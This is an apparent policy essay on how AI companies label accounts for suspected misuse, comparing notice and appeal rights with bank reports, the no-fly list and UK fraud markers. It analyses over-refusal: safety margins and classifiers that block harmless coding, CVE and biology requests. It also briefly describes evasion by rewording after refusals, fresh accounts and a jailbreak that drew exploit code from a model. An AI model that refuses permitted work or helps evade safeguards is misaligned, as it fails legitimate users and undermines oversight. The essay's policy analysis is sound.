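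The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about school discipline in *Goss v. Lopez*, a 1975 case that Citron discusses, in which nine students challenged temporary suspensions. The Court refused to require full hearings with evidence, because too little was at stake to justify the expense for every suspension. But it required schools to tell students what they were accused of and let them give their side, usually in a short conversation.

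AI companies could follow the same principle. Once OpenAI had built the software, sending notices and files would cost very little. Human review is expensive, though, and when a delay ends within days, the expense could easily outweigh the harm from the delay. Citron's point about repairs that help everyone justifies some of those reviews, but not the ones that depend on a single user's permission letter.

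The objection is much weaker when a label does more than slow the user down. A security tester whose model refuses most security work may be unable to do the job, and a user who unknowingly gets a weaker model may rely on a worse answer. OpenAI's current procedures don't reliably give more recourse to users who lose more. A user with repeated blocks can ask Support for help, but an app's customer who has lost all access over suspected biology misuse has no remedy.

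## The case for keeping labels confidential

The main argument for keeping labels confidential is that disclosure helps attackers evade them. An attacker may need dozens of attempts to get working exploit code out of an AI assistant, rewording the request after each refusal. A misuse label lets OpenAI respond to the whole pattern instead of judging each attempt on its own. If OpenAI tells the attacker about the label, the attacker can open a new account with a clean history or behave well until the label expires.

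Keeping a label secret achieves little when its effects are obvious. If a request to rename spreadsheet columns triggers a safety check, an attacker can guess why. In an older version of its notice, OpenAI told some users, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk." The case for confidentiality is stronger when users may not notice a label's effects, such as closer monitoring or a stricter threshold for refusing requests.

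Supporters of secrecy can also point out that one missed attacker may do more damage than labels do to thousands of programmers. If 10,000 harmless programmers each lost five hours to labels, at $60 an hour, the total loss would be $3 million, while a single attack on a hospital might cost $30 million. But the fair comparison is between the good and the harm that notices would do. If notices saved the programmers a tenth of their lost time, they would be worth $300,000. They would do more harm than good if they raised the chance of a $30 million attack succeeding by more than one percentage point.

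A label that expires within days seems to need less procedure than a criminal record that lasts for life. Few reviewers can tell an authorised security test from an attack, and OpenAI needs those same people to find attackers, so every appeal takes them away from that work. Attackers can appeal too, and they can use a language model to write as many plausible letters as they want.

### Suspicious activity reports

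The closest legal precedent is the suspicious activity report, which US banks file about their own customers with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must report one if, for example, it suspects the money comes from crime, or the transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file after first noticing the facts, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect at that point.

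The bank may not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN (2012) warned that employees who reveal a report can face civil and criminal penalties. The law also protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file.

Banks also have to keep secret the fact that they did not file a report. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) gives the example of someone who sues a bank and asks for its papers on three companies, only the first of which the bank has reported. If the bank hands over papers showing that it didn't report the other two, but nothing similar for the first, the person suing can infer that it reported the first. An AI company would have the same problem if it sent notices to most labelled users but not to suspected attackers. Anyone whose answers slowed down without a notice could infer that the company suspected them of being an attacker.

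The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) restates the US regulators' reasons for keeping these reports secret. Disclosure could alert suspects to an investigation, discourage banks from reporting and even endanger the people who file. The worry about alerting suspects applies fairly well to AI accounts. The danger to filers mostly doesn't, because users can't threaten a classifier. Disclosure also probably wouldn't discourage OpenAI from looking for misuse, since it has its own reasons to look.

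The ban covers only the report and anything that would reveal it, not the underlying facts. A bank may discuss dates and amounts with the customer, ask where the money came from, and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess from this that a report exists. An AI company that copied the rule could tell the programmer that last week's login tests had slowed down this week's answers. It would only have to keep any report to the police secret.

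### Customers who get no explanation

Banks have often told customers much less than the law allows. *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (The New York Times, 2023) examined more than 500 cases in which banks had dropped customers, usually with no useful explanation. Some people couldn't pay their bills, and small businesses struggled to make payroll. Banks often took weeks to send customers their money. Customers didn't know whether they had a black mark that would cause the same trouble at the next bank.

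Bryan Delaney, who owns bars in New York, often rounded cash deposits down to the nearest thousand to keep the accounts simple for new staff. Chase closed the bar's account and several personal ones. A spokesperson for the bank later told a newspaper that the problem was a pattern of deposits just below the $10,000 threshold for federal reporting. Delaney said he had filled in plenty of the forms for larger deposits over the years, which the bank could presumably have checked.

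A customer's explanation doesn't help if nobody who can change the decision will listen. Rosanna Bynoe and her husband lost their Chase accounts after sending weekly payments to a susu, a community savings pool. Her husband showed a branch banker that the savings had come back as a lump sum every year for three years, but Chase did not reverse its decision. Citi and Bank of America were willing to keep the couple as customers.

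These cases can't show how often banks are wrong, because they come from people who complained. Nearly 200 complaints were about Chase, which had 80 million retail customers. But the banks weren't tracking their errors either, according to the newspaper. Chase's spokesperson said "the vast majority of closures are correct", meaning consistent with the bank's regulatory obligations. A closure can meet that standard even if the customer did nothing wrong. Trew, defending the industry in the American Bankers Association's journal, replied that involuntary closures are rare and driven largely by the national interest in keeping criminals out of the financial system.

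The regulators' 2026 statement encourages banks to tell customers more. It changes no law, but Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises banks to rewrite customer scripts that have staff say nothing by default. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to go further and require explanations. The banks' record supports Pratt, since many customers heard nothing even though the 2010 rule already allowed banks to discuss the underlying facts.

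### What could replace individual rights

Supporters of secrecy can propose protections that don't require a company to tell users their labels. The simplest is to limit what a label may change. If a cybersecurity label affected only cybersecurity requests, the programmer could rename spreadsheet columns at normal speed. OpenAI would lose little, because its classifiers would still check each request for dangerous content. A ban on sharing labels with other companies would protect users from the repeated rejections that former bank customers fear.

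Automatic expiry also protects users, but it won't help the programmer without a hard limit, because each week's login tests can extend the label. A company could let its systems renew a label for up to, say, 30 days, then require a person to approve any extension. Reviewers would then spend their time on the labels that do the most harm.

Published error rates would let outsiders judge whether a company labels too many people. OpenAI says only that it expects its API cybersecurity safeguards to affect a small portion of traffic, which doesn't show how many of the affected users are harmless. To find out, an outside auditor could draw 400 labelled accounts at random and have two reviewers read each one. If they judged 80 of the labels wrong, the company could publish an error rate of 20%, give or take about four percentage points.

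Someone has to make companies publish the figures, and the banking precedent is discouraging. In 2020, Congress ordered federal agencies to publish statistics on how often banks' reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. More than five years later the agencies still hadn't done so, according to Anthony (2026), in *Testimony Before the United States House Committee on Financial Services*. Anthony, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and is a critic of the system, said that banks and other financial firms filed 28.7 million reports in a year and that these led to only 275 investigations. But the 28.7 million include routine reports of large cash transactions, and the 275 are only the criminal investigations by the tax authority. Without the official statistics, neither Anthony nor the system's defenders can show how well it works.

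### What audits and appeals can find

An audit can find patterns that no single user could see. In October 2026 a federal bank regulator reported that nine of the top US banks had dropped customers over their political or religious views (CBS News, *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*). A customer who appealed would have known only about their own closure, with no others to compare it to. An auditor of AI risk labels could likewise check whether a company labels people more often when they write in a particular language.

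Audits can also find false negatives. An auditor can open test accounts, behave like an attacker and see whether the company labels those accounts. Appeals will never reveal these errors, because an attacker the company missed has no reason to appeal.

Auditors would find some mistaken labels even if users were never told about them. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of people applying for offensive-security jobs. The recruiter appealed and lost. If the story is accurate, an auditor who read the conversations would probably have recognised the résumés without the recruiter's help.

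But an auditor who read the programmer's login tests wouldn't know that the employer had given permission, and might well count the label as correct. The published error rate would then be too low. Contacting a sample of users after their labels had expired would make the figure more accurate, since some could prove they had permission, but it would come too late to help them with those labels.

### The no-fly list

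The US government has already tried secrecy backed by internal checks with its no-fly list, which names people who may not board commercial flights. The no-fly list is part of a larger terrorist watchlist that now holds more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. To add someone to the watchlist, officials generally need only "reasonable suspicion", a standard that requires more than a hunch but less evidence than an arrest does.

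Thirteen people whom airlines had turned away challenged the system in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), in federal district court in Oregon. One was Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran who was in Egypt with his family when an airline refused to let him board in April 2010. He missed medical evaluations in the United States and lost $899 a month in disability benefits. He got home in August, after the government allowed him a single trip.

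A traveller in Latif's position could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. If the name matched one on the watchlist, the complaint went to the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center, which reviewed the entry with the agency that had proposed it. The traveller then received a letter that did not reveal whether they were on the list, why, or whether they could fly in future. If the traveller went to court, the government showed its evidence to the judge but not to the traveller, and the judge decided only whether the listing was reasonable.

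The government argued that mistakes were unlikely because it updated the watchlist daily and audited it regularly. The court responded by citing the case of Ibrahim, a woman whom officials had put on the no-fly list in 2004 through human error. They soon took her off it, but didn't discover the original mistake until 2013, and she had trouble getting visas in the meantime. Her case shows that audits can miss an error for nine years, though one case can't show how many errors they miss.

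The court held that the procedure violated due process. Travellers weren't told what they were accused of, so they had to guess what evidence to send, and the file contained only the government's side. The low standard of suspicion made this worse. The court ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give them reasons they could respond to. It suggested unclassified summaries or disclosure to a lawyer with security clearance. The government could still withhold reasons for national security in particular cases, if a court could review that decision.

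In 2015 the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents who complained whether they were on the No Fly List. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, listed travellers learn which criterion they met and, when possible, get an unclassified summary of the reasons. They can reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. The American Civil Liberties Union argues in *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that the plaintiffs it represented still got no meaningful notice, evidence or hearing. But a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (Judge Fisher, 2019).

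The new procedure still has gaps. In January 2025 the federal privacy oversight board recommended reasonable deadlines for complaints, annual public reports on the watchlist, and a study of whether lawyers with security clearance could represent travellers (PCLOB, 2025).

### From airports to AI assistants

*Latif* doesn't bind OpenAI because OpenAI isn't part of the government. The stakes are also lower for most programmers, who can try another assistant, than for the plaintiffs, many of whom had no practical way to travel overseas except by air. And notice is riskier for an AI company, because an attacker may need only a new email address to start over, while a traveller can't easily change identity.

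The court's reasoning about errors applies more widely. OpenAI also acts on suspicion, and its file on the programmer is just as one-sided.

The no-fly list plaintiffs wanted notice only after an airline had turned them away, when they already knew that something was wrong. An AI company could similarly tell the programmer about the label once answers slow down, and say nothing to people whose accounts it is only monitoring. The stricter refusal boundary is a harder case because it harms honest users who may not know it exists, but notifying users would also reveal it to attackers who might not have guessed it. If OpenAI withheld notice of the boundary, an outside auditor could check its reasons, as a judge can for the no-fly list.

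## The case for limited rights and for verification

Supporters of limited rights would treat AI users much as the US government now treats travellers on its no-fly list, who get a summary of the reasons for their listing while a court can see the rest. The company would tell users that they have a label, its general category, what it changes and when it ends. A person would review the label on request. The company would keep its signals and thresholds secret from users but show both to an independent reviewer.

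Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a procedure with all these parts. They mostly offer verification, which lets users lift restrictions by proving their age, identity or profession without disputing the label. This works well for a fact such as age but badly for the programmer, because a passport can't show what the login tests were for.

### How a limited review would work

The programmer's notice on Monday might read: "Your account has a cybersecurity label because of recent activity. Some answers will take longer until 14 June. You can ask a person to review this." It would not list the flagged requests or the number needed to trigger a label.

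The programmer would have to work out from the category what had gone wrong, which is easy after spending a week attacking a login system. Someone like the recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in job applicants' résumés would find it harder, and might never connect a "cybersecurity" label with hiring. A narrower category, such as "hacking techniques in uploaded documents", would help honest users more. It would probably give attackers little new information, since they know what they asked for.

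A good reviewer could make up for some of what the notice leaves out by asking questions. Anyone who read the flagged messages would see that the case depends on who owns the login system. The reviewer could ask whether the programmer tests software for an employer and has a letter giving permission. The programmer could send the letter without seeing the file, and the reviewer would then have to check the letter with the employer.

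If the reviewer keeps the label, they should at least give the programmer a usable reason, such as "the letter doesn't name the system you tested", which reveals nothing about the classifier.

A programmer who still disagreed could go to the independent reviewer, who would privately read the flagged messages, the signals, the thresholds and the first reviewer's notes, as a judge can examine a trade secret. The programmer would get a decision and a short summary. It is less clear whether the decision should bind OpenAI when the user wants help with exploit code. One compromise would let the independent reviewer order OpenAI to end delays but only recommend that it restore help with dangerous work.

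Nobody will request a review of a label they don't know about. If OpenAI kept some labels secret, it would have to send those files, or at least a random sample of them, to the independent reviewer without waiting for a request.

The workload looks manageable. If a company labels 100,000 accounts a year, 5% of the owners ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. If a tenth of those cases go on to the independent reviewer and take three hours each, they add another 1,500 hours. If every labelled user asked, the company would need about 20 reviewers, so the workload depends heavily on how many attackers would file requests to waste its time. A limit of one review per label would help.

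The procedure would still miss errors that users would catch if they had full access to the file. For example, a developer who could see which script was flagged would point out that it only exported the developer's own customer records, which a reviewer who doesn't know the product may not think to ask about.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI's age checks come closest to limited rights in practice. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics discussed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the age of the account. The estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may find that their account has moved to ChatGPT for Teens.

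OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The account stays open, but it has tighter limits on violent, sexual and romantic content, lacks some features and shows no advertising. The user can see the age category in the account settings but cannot edit the date of birth there. An adult in this position knows about the label, its effect and the remedy, but not which signals led to the label. The label has no end date, although a later prediction can reverse it.

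To leave teen mode, an adult verifies their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It reads the date of birth on the ID and compares the ID photo with the selfie. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen limits and stops running age prediction on the account. A baker who chats at three in the morning therefore won't be put back in teen mode a month later, but the programmer has no such protection.

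Some adults can't start the age check. If an updated prediction has moved them into teen mode, they can verify their age at any time, but for everyone else the option depends on the account. OpenAI admits that a bug in its mobile apps has been showing the option to people who can't use it. Users can also email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens after they object.

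OpenAI concedes that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, published around the global launch in January 2026, reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode, but gave no count. It also reported that the system leans towards the teen setting when a user's age is uncertain, which means OpenAI deliberately accepts some of these mistakes.

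OpenAI could easily publish a minimum figure for how many adults it has mislabeled as teens. Nearly every adult who passes Persona's check after a teen label is a confirmed false positive, and OpenAI must know how many there are. The figure would leave out adults who never noticed the label, didn't care or refused to send a selfie.

### Trusted access for security professionals

For security work, both companies ask users to prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. To get Blue, individuals must be in a region where OpenAI offers it, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key.

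OpenAI also requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and reviews requests before granting access. It considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous. For example, a programmer who tests one employer's login page is harmless but does little to strengthen the broader ecosystem.

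Approval might not help the programmer much anyway. Under Blue, the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less security work, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Getting fewer refusals from Astra requires Red, for which OpenAI assesses whole organisations. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks. OpenAI warns that its systems may block, slow or reroute a request even after approval.

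Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and Specialized Access extends this to critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are running late.

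| Programme | Who can apply | Who decides | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Adults with an eligible paid plan and a security key | OpenAI | Another attempt, if the system offers one |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Anthropic | New application after seven days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that can document their testing work | Anthropic | New application after seven days |
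| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Anthropic, with the US government | New application after seven days |

Neither company describes an appeal in which someone reconsiders the refusal itself. OpenAI's Support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, someone signing as "Smith" told an applicant that verification "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI has since allowed retries in some cases.

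Anthropic suggests that refused applicants reapply with stronger evidence, which is useful advice if they know what was missing. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed general grounds for refusing an organisation, including failure to confirm what it does, the legal environment it operates in, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant could guess which ground applied, but could do little about its country's laws. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

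A fault at OpenAI shows how users can be left without access when they have no appeal. The company removed Blue access from some individual accounts because of a technical problem in its own verification process. It apologised and invited the affected users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes losing Blue to this fault after more than a month, reapplying as instructed and being found ineligible. By this account, Support could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. The user may have failed the second check for a good reason, but had no way to find out.

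### Access for biologists

Biologists depend on verification more than programmers do. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Its *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists. That programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, now takes applications, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its most capable model for biology and cybersecurity.

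OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, limits access to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". According to *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission.

### Who has to prove what

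Under US credit law, an agency that can't verify a disputed record must delete it. A verification route instead requires the user to supply the proof, and the company can keep its guess even if it can't confirm it.

There is a good reason to make users who dispute a teen label prove their age. OpenAI can't confirm anyone's age from the topics they discuss, so if it had to either verify or delete disputed labels, it would have to drop the teen label for every 15-year-old who disputed it. An adult can usually prove their age in a few minutes with a document that OpenAI can't otherwise see.

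The argument is weaker for misuse labels. No document can prove that the programmer has no bad intentions, so the programmer would always lose if OpenAI demanded that proof. OpenAI can rarely prove bad intentions either. A rule requiring OpenAI to check the employer's letter and explain any refusal would split the burden of proof, but neither company's verification programme includes such a rule.

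Companies may also start to let users appeal by verifying their identity. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes a change to Anthropic's privacy policy, due to take effect in July 2026, that might give this option to users whose accounts were flagged, mainly for possible fraud. Verification makes sense if the company suspects a stolen or fake identity, but it wouldn't help a developer who was warned about the content of a prompt.

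Verification has one large advantage over an ordinary appeal because it makes starting over harder. An attacker who has shown a passport will struggle to return under the same name. A company can therefore be more generous with verified users without revealing anything about its classifiers.

### Privacy, and people without the right papers

The loss of privacy falls on the adults OpenAI misclassifies. Only they have to send images of their face and passport to a company they may never have heard of. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to "cancel my subscription and delete my account" if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

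OpenAI's seven-day limit and its promise not to receive the images reduce the risk. Users can also skip verification and stay in teen mode. This makes little difference to someone who wants recipes, but it matters a good deal to a novelist writing a love scene.

Anthropic keeps more control over the data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, but Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic sets the retention period but doesn't say how long it is. Appeals are easier to decide with the original document, so deleting it quickly would make careful review harder.

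The cyber programmes have another drawback. By default, Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. A security tester who wants fewer restrictions therefore has to accept more monitoring, which a client's contract may forbid.

Other people can't use the route at all:

- **People without suitable ID.** Anthropic accepts only a physical, unexpired government document with a photo. It rejects digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so a refugee waiting for permanent papers would probably fail. OpenAI's age check is easier in countries where a selfie is enough.
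- **Employees.** OpenAI's individual Daybreak route requires a security setting that isn't available on accounts managed by an enterprise. Anthropic takes one application per organisation, from an owner or administrator. If the programmer's employer doesn't apply, the programmer can't apply from the work account.
- **Freelance security testers.** They can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if clients pay them to attack systems all day. Registering a company may not be enough. Without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, the firm must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.
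- **Independent biologists.** OpenAI requires an institution, which rules out a virologist between jobs, however well qualified.

Most people who don't qualify for verification because they lack an employer, a document or a second certified colleague are no more dangerous than those who do qualify. If a company offered only verification, they would keep their risk labels. These users would gain the most from a human reviewer willing to consider unusual evidence.

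### Fraud markers in the UK

The UK has long had something close to limited rights for people suspected of fraud. Cifas, a non-profit, runs a national fraud database for its members, such as banks, insurers and phone companies. A member that believes a customer has committed fraud can file a marker, which other members see when that person applies to them. The marker can last six years. Members filed more than 420,000 cases in 2024, over half of them about identity fraud, in which the person named may be the victim.

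Suppose a student lets a friend pay £900 into the student's bank account, then gives the friend the money in cash. The money turns out to be stolen, and the bank files a marker for money laundering. The bank doesn't need a conviction to do this, but Cifas requires reasonable grounds to believe that fraud took place and evidence clear enough to take to the police. That is a higher standard than the "reasonable suspicion" behind the US watchlist.

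Notice is the weak part of the system. The student probably agreed to a general warning about fraud databases when opening the account, but may learn of the marker only after the bank closes the account and other banks refuse to open one. The student can then ask Cifas for the data it holds, free of charge, and should normally get an answer within a month. The answer includes the name of the bank, the type of fraud and the date, but not the evidence, which the bank keeps.

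The student has to complain to the bank first, and the bank normally has eight weeks to reply. After that, the student can ask Cifas to review the marker or take the bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The ombudsman expects the bank to show that the student knowingly took part. It can accept sensitive evidence in confidence and give the student only a summary. If the student accepts the ombudsman's final decision, the bank has to comply.

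The student therefore has an outsider who can see the evidence and overrule the company, which a ChatGPT user in teen mode lacks. But the ChatGPT user gets an email on the day the label changes, and a similar email might have saved the student months of unexplained refusals. Neither system would prevent a company from offering both outside review and same-day notice.

The British process takes months, though, so it would be useless for AI labels that expire within days. It makes more sense for a six-year marker that many companies can see. The AI label best suited to an ombudsman is OpenAI's block on an app's customer over suspected biology misuse, because the block has no end date and the customer has no document to send to get it lifted.

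## How often labels are wrong and whether appeals find the errors

An ombudsman can help only if a label is wrong and somebody can show that it is. The value of a right to contest labels therefore depends on how many are wrong, what kind of mistake produced them, and how many of the people affected appeal. There is little public evidence on any of these. The best figures concern outright bans, which are easier to count than milder labels. For the rest, working through hypothetical numbers helps.

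### What counts as a wrong label

Some labels are factually wrong. If ChatGPT puts a 40-year-old in teen mode, an OpenAI employee and an ombudsman would both conclude from the user's passport that the label is wrong.

The programmer's label comes from misread context. The programmer did make the flagged requests, but the employer had authorised them. Anthropic recognises this problem in its description of the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, where it says the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Even a careful reviewer who asks about both will sometimes misjudge the answers.

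Other labels are predictions, which no single fact can refute. Suppose OpenAI restricts an account because 2% of accounts with similar histories go on to attempt a serious attack. The owner replies that they have never attacked anyone and never will. That is probably true, but it doesn't contradict the prediction, which implies that 98% of people with this label won't attempt an attack. OpenAI could test the prediction only by following a group of such accounts. If about 100 out of 5,000 attempted an attack, the 2% estimate was accurate, but if only three did, it was much too high.

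Someone with this kind of label can still argue that a 2% risk is too low to justify the restriction, but that is an objection to OpenAI's policy. They can also argue that OpenAI compared them with the wrong people. For example, the programmer should be compared with employed security testers, who presumably attack strangers much less often than other people who ask for exploit code. This argument also depends on context, and a letter from the employer would support it.

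Whether an appeal succeeds can depend on how the label is worded. Suppose a programmer with no harmful intent asks an AI assistant for exploit code. The label "this account has requested exploit code" would be accurate, so the programmer would have grounds to appeal only if the label made a false claim, such as "this account belongs to an attacker." The label "this account is riskier than average" may be true even though the programmer is harmless, so a company that wanted to win every appeal would choose that wording.

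### Harmless requests that a company blocks on purpose

A company can also block a harmless request without having misjudged it. Anthropic chooses to block some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and people find jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past the safeguards. Any small failure would let a dangerous request through if a classifier blocked only the clearly dangerous ones, but with a margin, the request let through is more likely to be harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

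Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and a user would have something different to dispute in each:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do | What a user could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block | Whether the request really belongs here |
| High-risk dual use | Attacking a client's system to test it | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users | Whether the user has permission |
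| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Very little, because Anthropic already considers the risk low |
| Benign | Debugging, or reading security logs | Allow, though the margin catches some | Very little, because Anthropic already agrees that the work is harmless |

In the bottom two rows, a user could prove that a blocked request was harmless without revealing a mistake, because Anthropic might have already thought it was harmless when it set the margin that blocked it. The user's complaint would be that the margin is too wide, but Anthropic has to set one width for everybody.

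In June 2026, Anthropic began blocking more requests after a failure it considered minor. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it couldn't check their nationality. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This fits Citron's point that officials more readily fix errors that let a threat through than errors that hurt harmless people. But Anthropic also had an unusually good reason to act, because its best public model had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

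SC Media reported that security researchers were seeing Fable 5 block benign tasks, and that Anthropic's announcement had called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that mentions of CVEs, the standard catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, frequently sent requests to a weaker model. Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign, so it would presumably agree that some of these blocks affected harmless work. The complaints don't show how common such blocks are, because people rarely post about requests that go through.

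These are all flags on requests, and they become a problem for labels when a company counts them. If 10 of a programmer's 12 flags fall within the safety margin, the account looks suspicious mainly because the company was being cautious. The company could avoid this by leaving such flags out of the count.

Labels can also have safety margins. ChatGPT, for example, reportedly leans towards the teen setting. Adults mislabelled as teens can still get the label removed, because a passport gives OpenAI new evidence of their age. Someone whose debugging question falls within Anthropic's margin has no equivalent document to send and would have to apply for one of the verification programmes.

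### The biology update

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, so a user who wanted help with a blood test result got an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic expected many false positives but preferred them to delaying the release by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by fixing the classifier itself, so users benefited without having to file disputes. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used those rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests.

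Getting the same result through individual disputes would have been very slow. If Fable 5 had been making 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, the update would have prevented 850 of them. Reviewing 850 disputes a day at 20 minutes each would take about 35 full-time reviewers, and people who asked about blood tests afterwards would still have got the weaker model.

The 85% is a reduction in fallbacks, which is not exactly the same as a reduction in errors. The old classifier may have been right to stop some of the requests that now get through, and Anthropic doesn't give figures for dangerous requests missed before and after the update. The remaining 15% includes professional virology, which Anthropic intends to block, and harmless questions that still fall within the margin. Outsiders therefore can't work out the false positive rate before or after the update from this information.

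The update could also fix only mistakes about content, such as flagging questions about cholesterol, which are harmless whoever asks them. Retraining would not give the classifier facts about individual users, such as whether a particular virologist works on vaccines.

### Why an accurate classifier can produce mostly wrong labels

The proportion of labels that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who belong to the group the label is meant to identify. Suppose an AI company has 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people, misuse the system. Its classifier correctly labels 90% of the misusers and wrongly labels 0.1% of everyone else.

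The company labels 900 of the 1,000 misusers. It also wrongly labels 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 users, which is about 10,000 people, so only about 8% of the labels are right.

A labelled user is still about 800 times as likely to be a misuser as a user picked at random, so it makes sense for the company to look at the account more closely. A brief extra check might be reasonable when the chance of misuse is 8%, but a ban would be hard to defend without better evidence.

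A company that looks for several kinds of misuse can make more of these mistakes. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly labelled 0.1% of users, and their mistakes fell on different people, about 100,000 of the 10 million would have a wrong label. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap a good deal, since a security tester can set off more than one classifier.

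### What appeals would change

Suppose 5% of the innocent people among the 10,900 labelled users appeal, along with 20% of the misusers, who may be keener to get their access back. If a reviewer decides 90% of cases correctly in each group, the reviewer clears 450 of the 500 innocent people who appeal and mistakenly clears 18 of the 180 misusers.

After the appeals, about 9,550 innocent people would still have their labels, and the share of labels that are correct would have risen from 8.3% to 8.5%. The company could still truthfully report that 69% of appeals succeeded, which would make the process sound generous.

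The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption changed | Right labels | Wrong labels | Innocent people cleared | Misusers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 10,000 | 450 | 18 |
| Half of the innocent people appeal, up from 5% | 900 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 18 |
| The reviewer is right 60% of the time, down from 90% | 900 | 10,000 | 300 | 72 |
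| The classifier wrongly labels 0.01%, down from 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 45 | 18 |
| Misuse is ten times as common | 9,000 | 10,000 | 450 | 180 |

The number of innocent people the reviewer clears depends most on how many of them appeal. A clear notice with a link to an appeal form might get more of them to appeal, though half is probably optimistic. If half did, appeals would rise from 680 to 5,180 a year, which is still only about one full-time reviewer's work.

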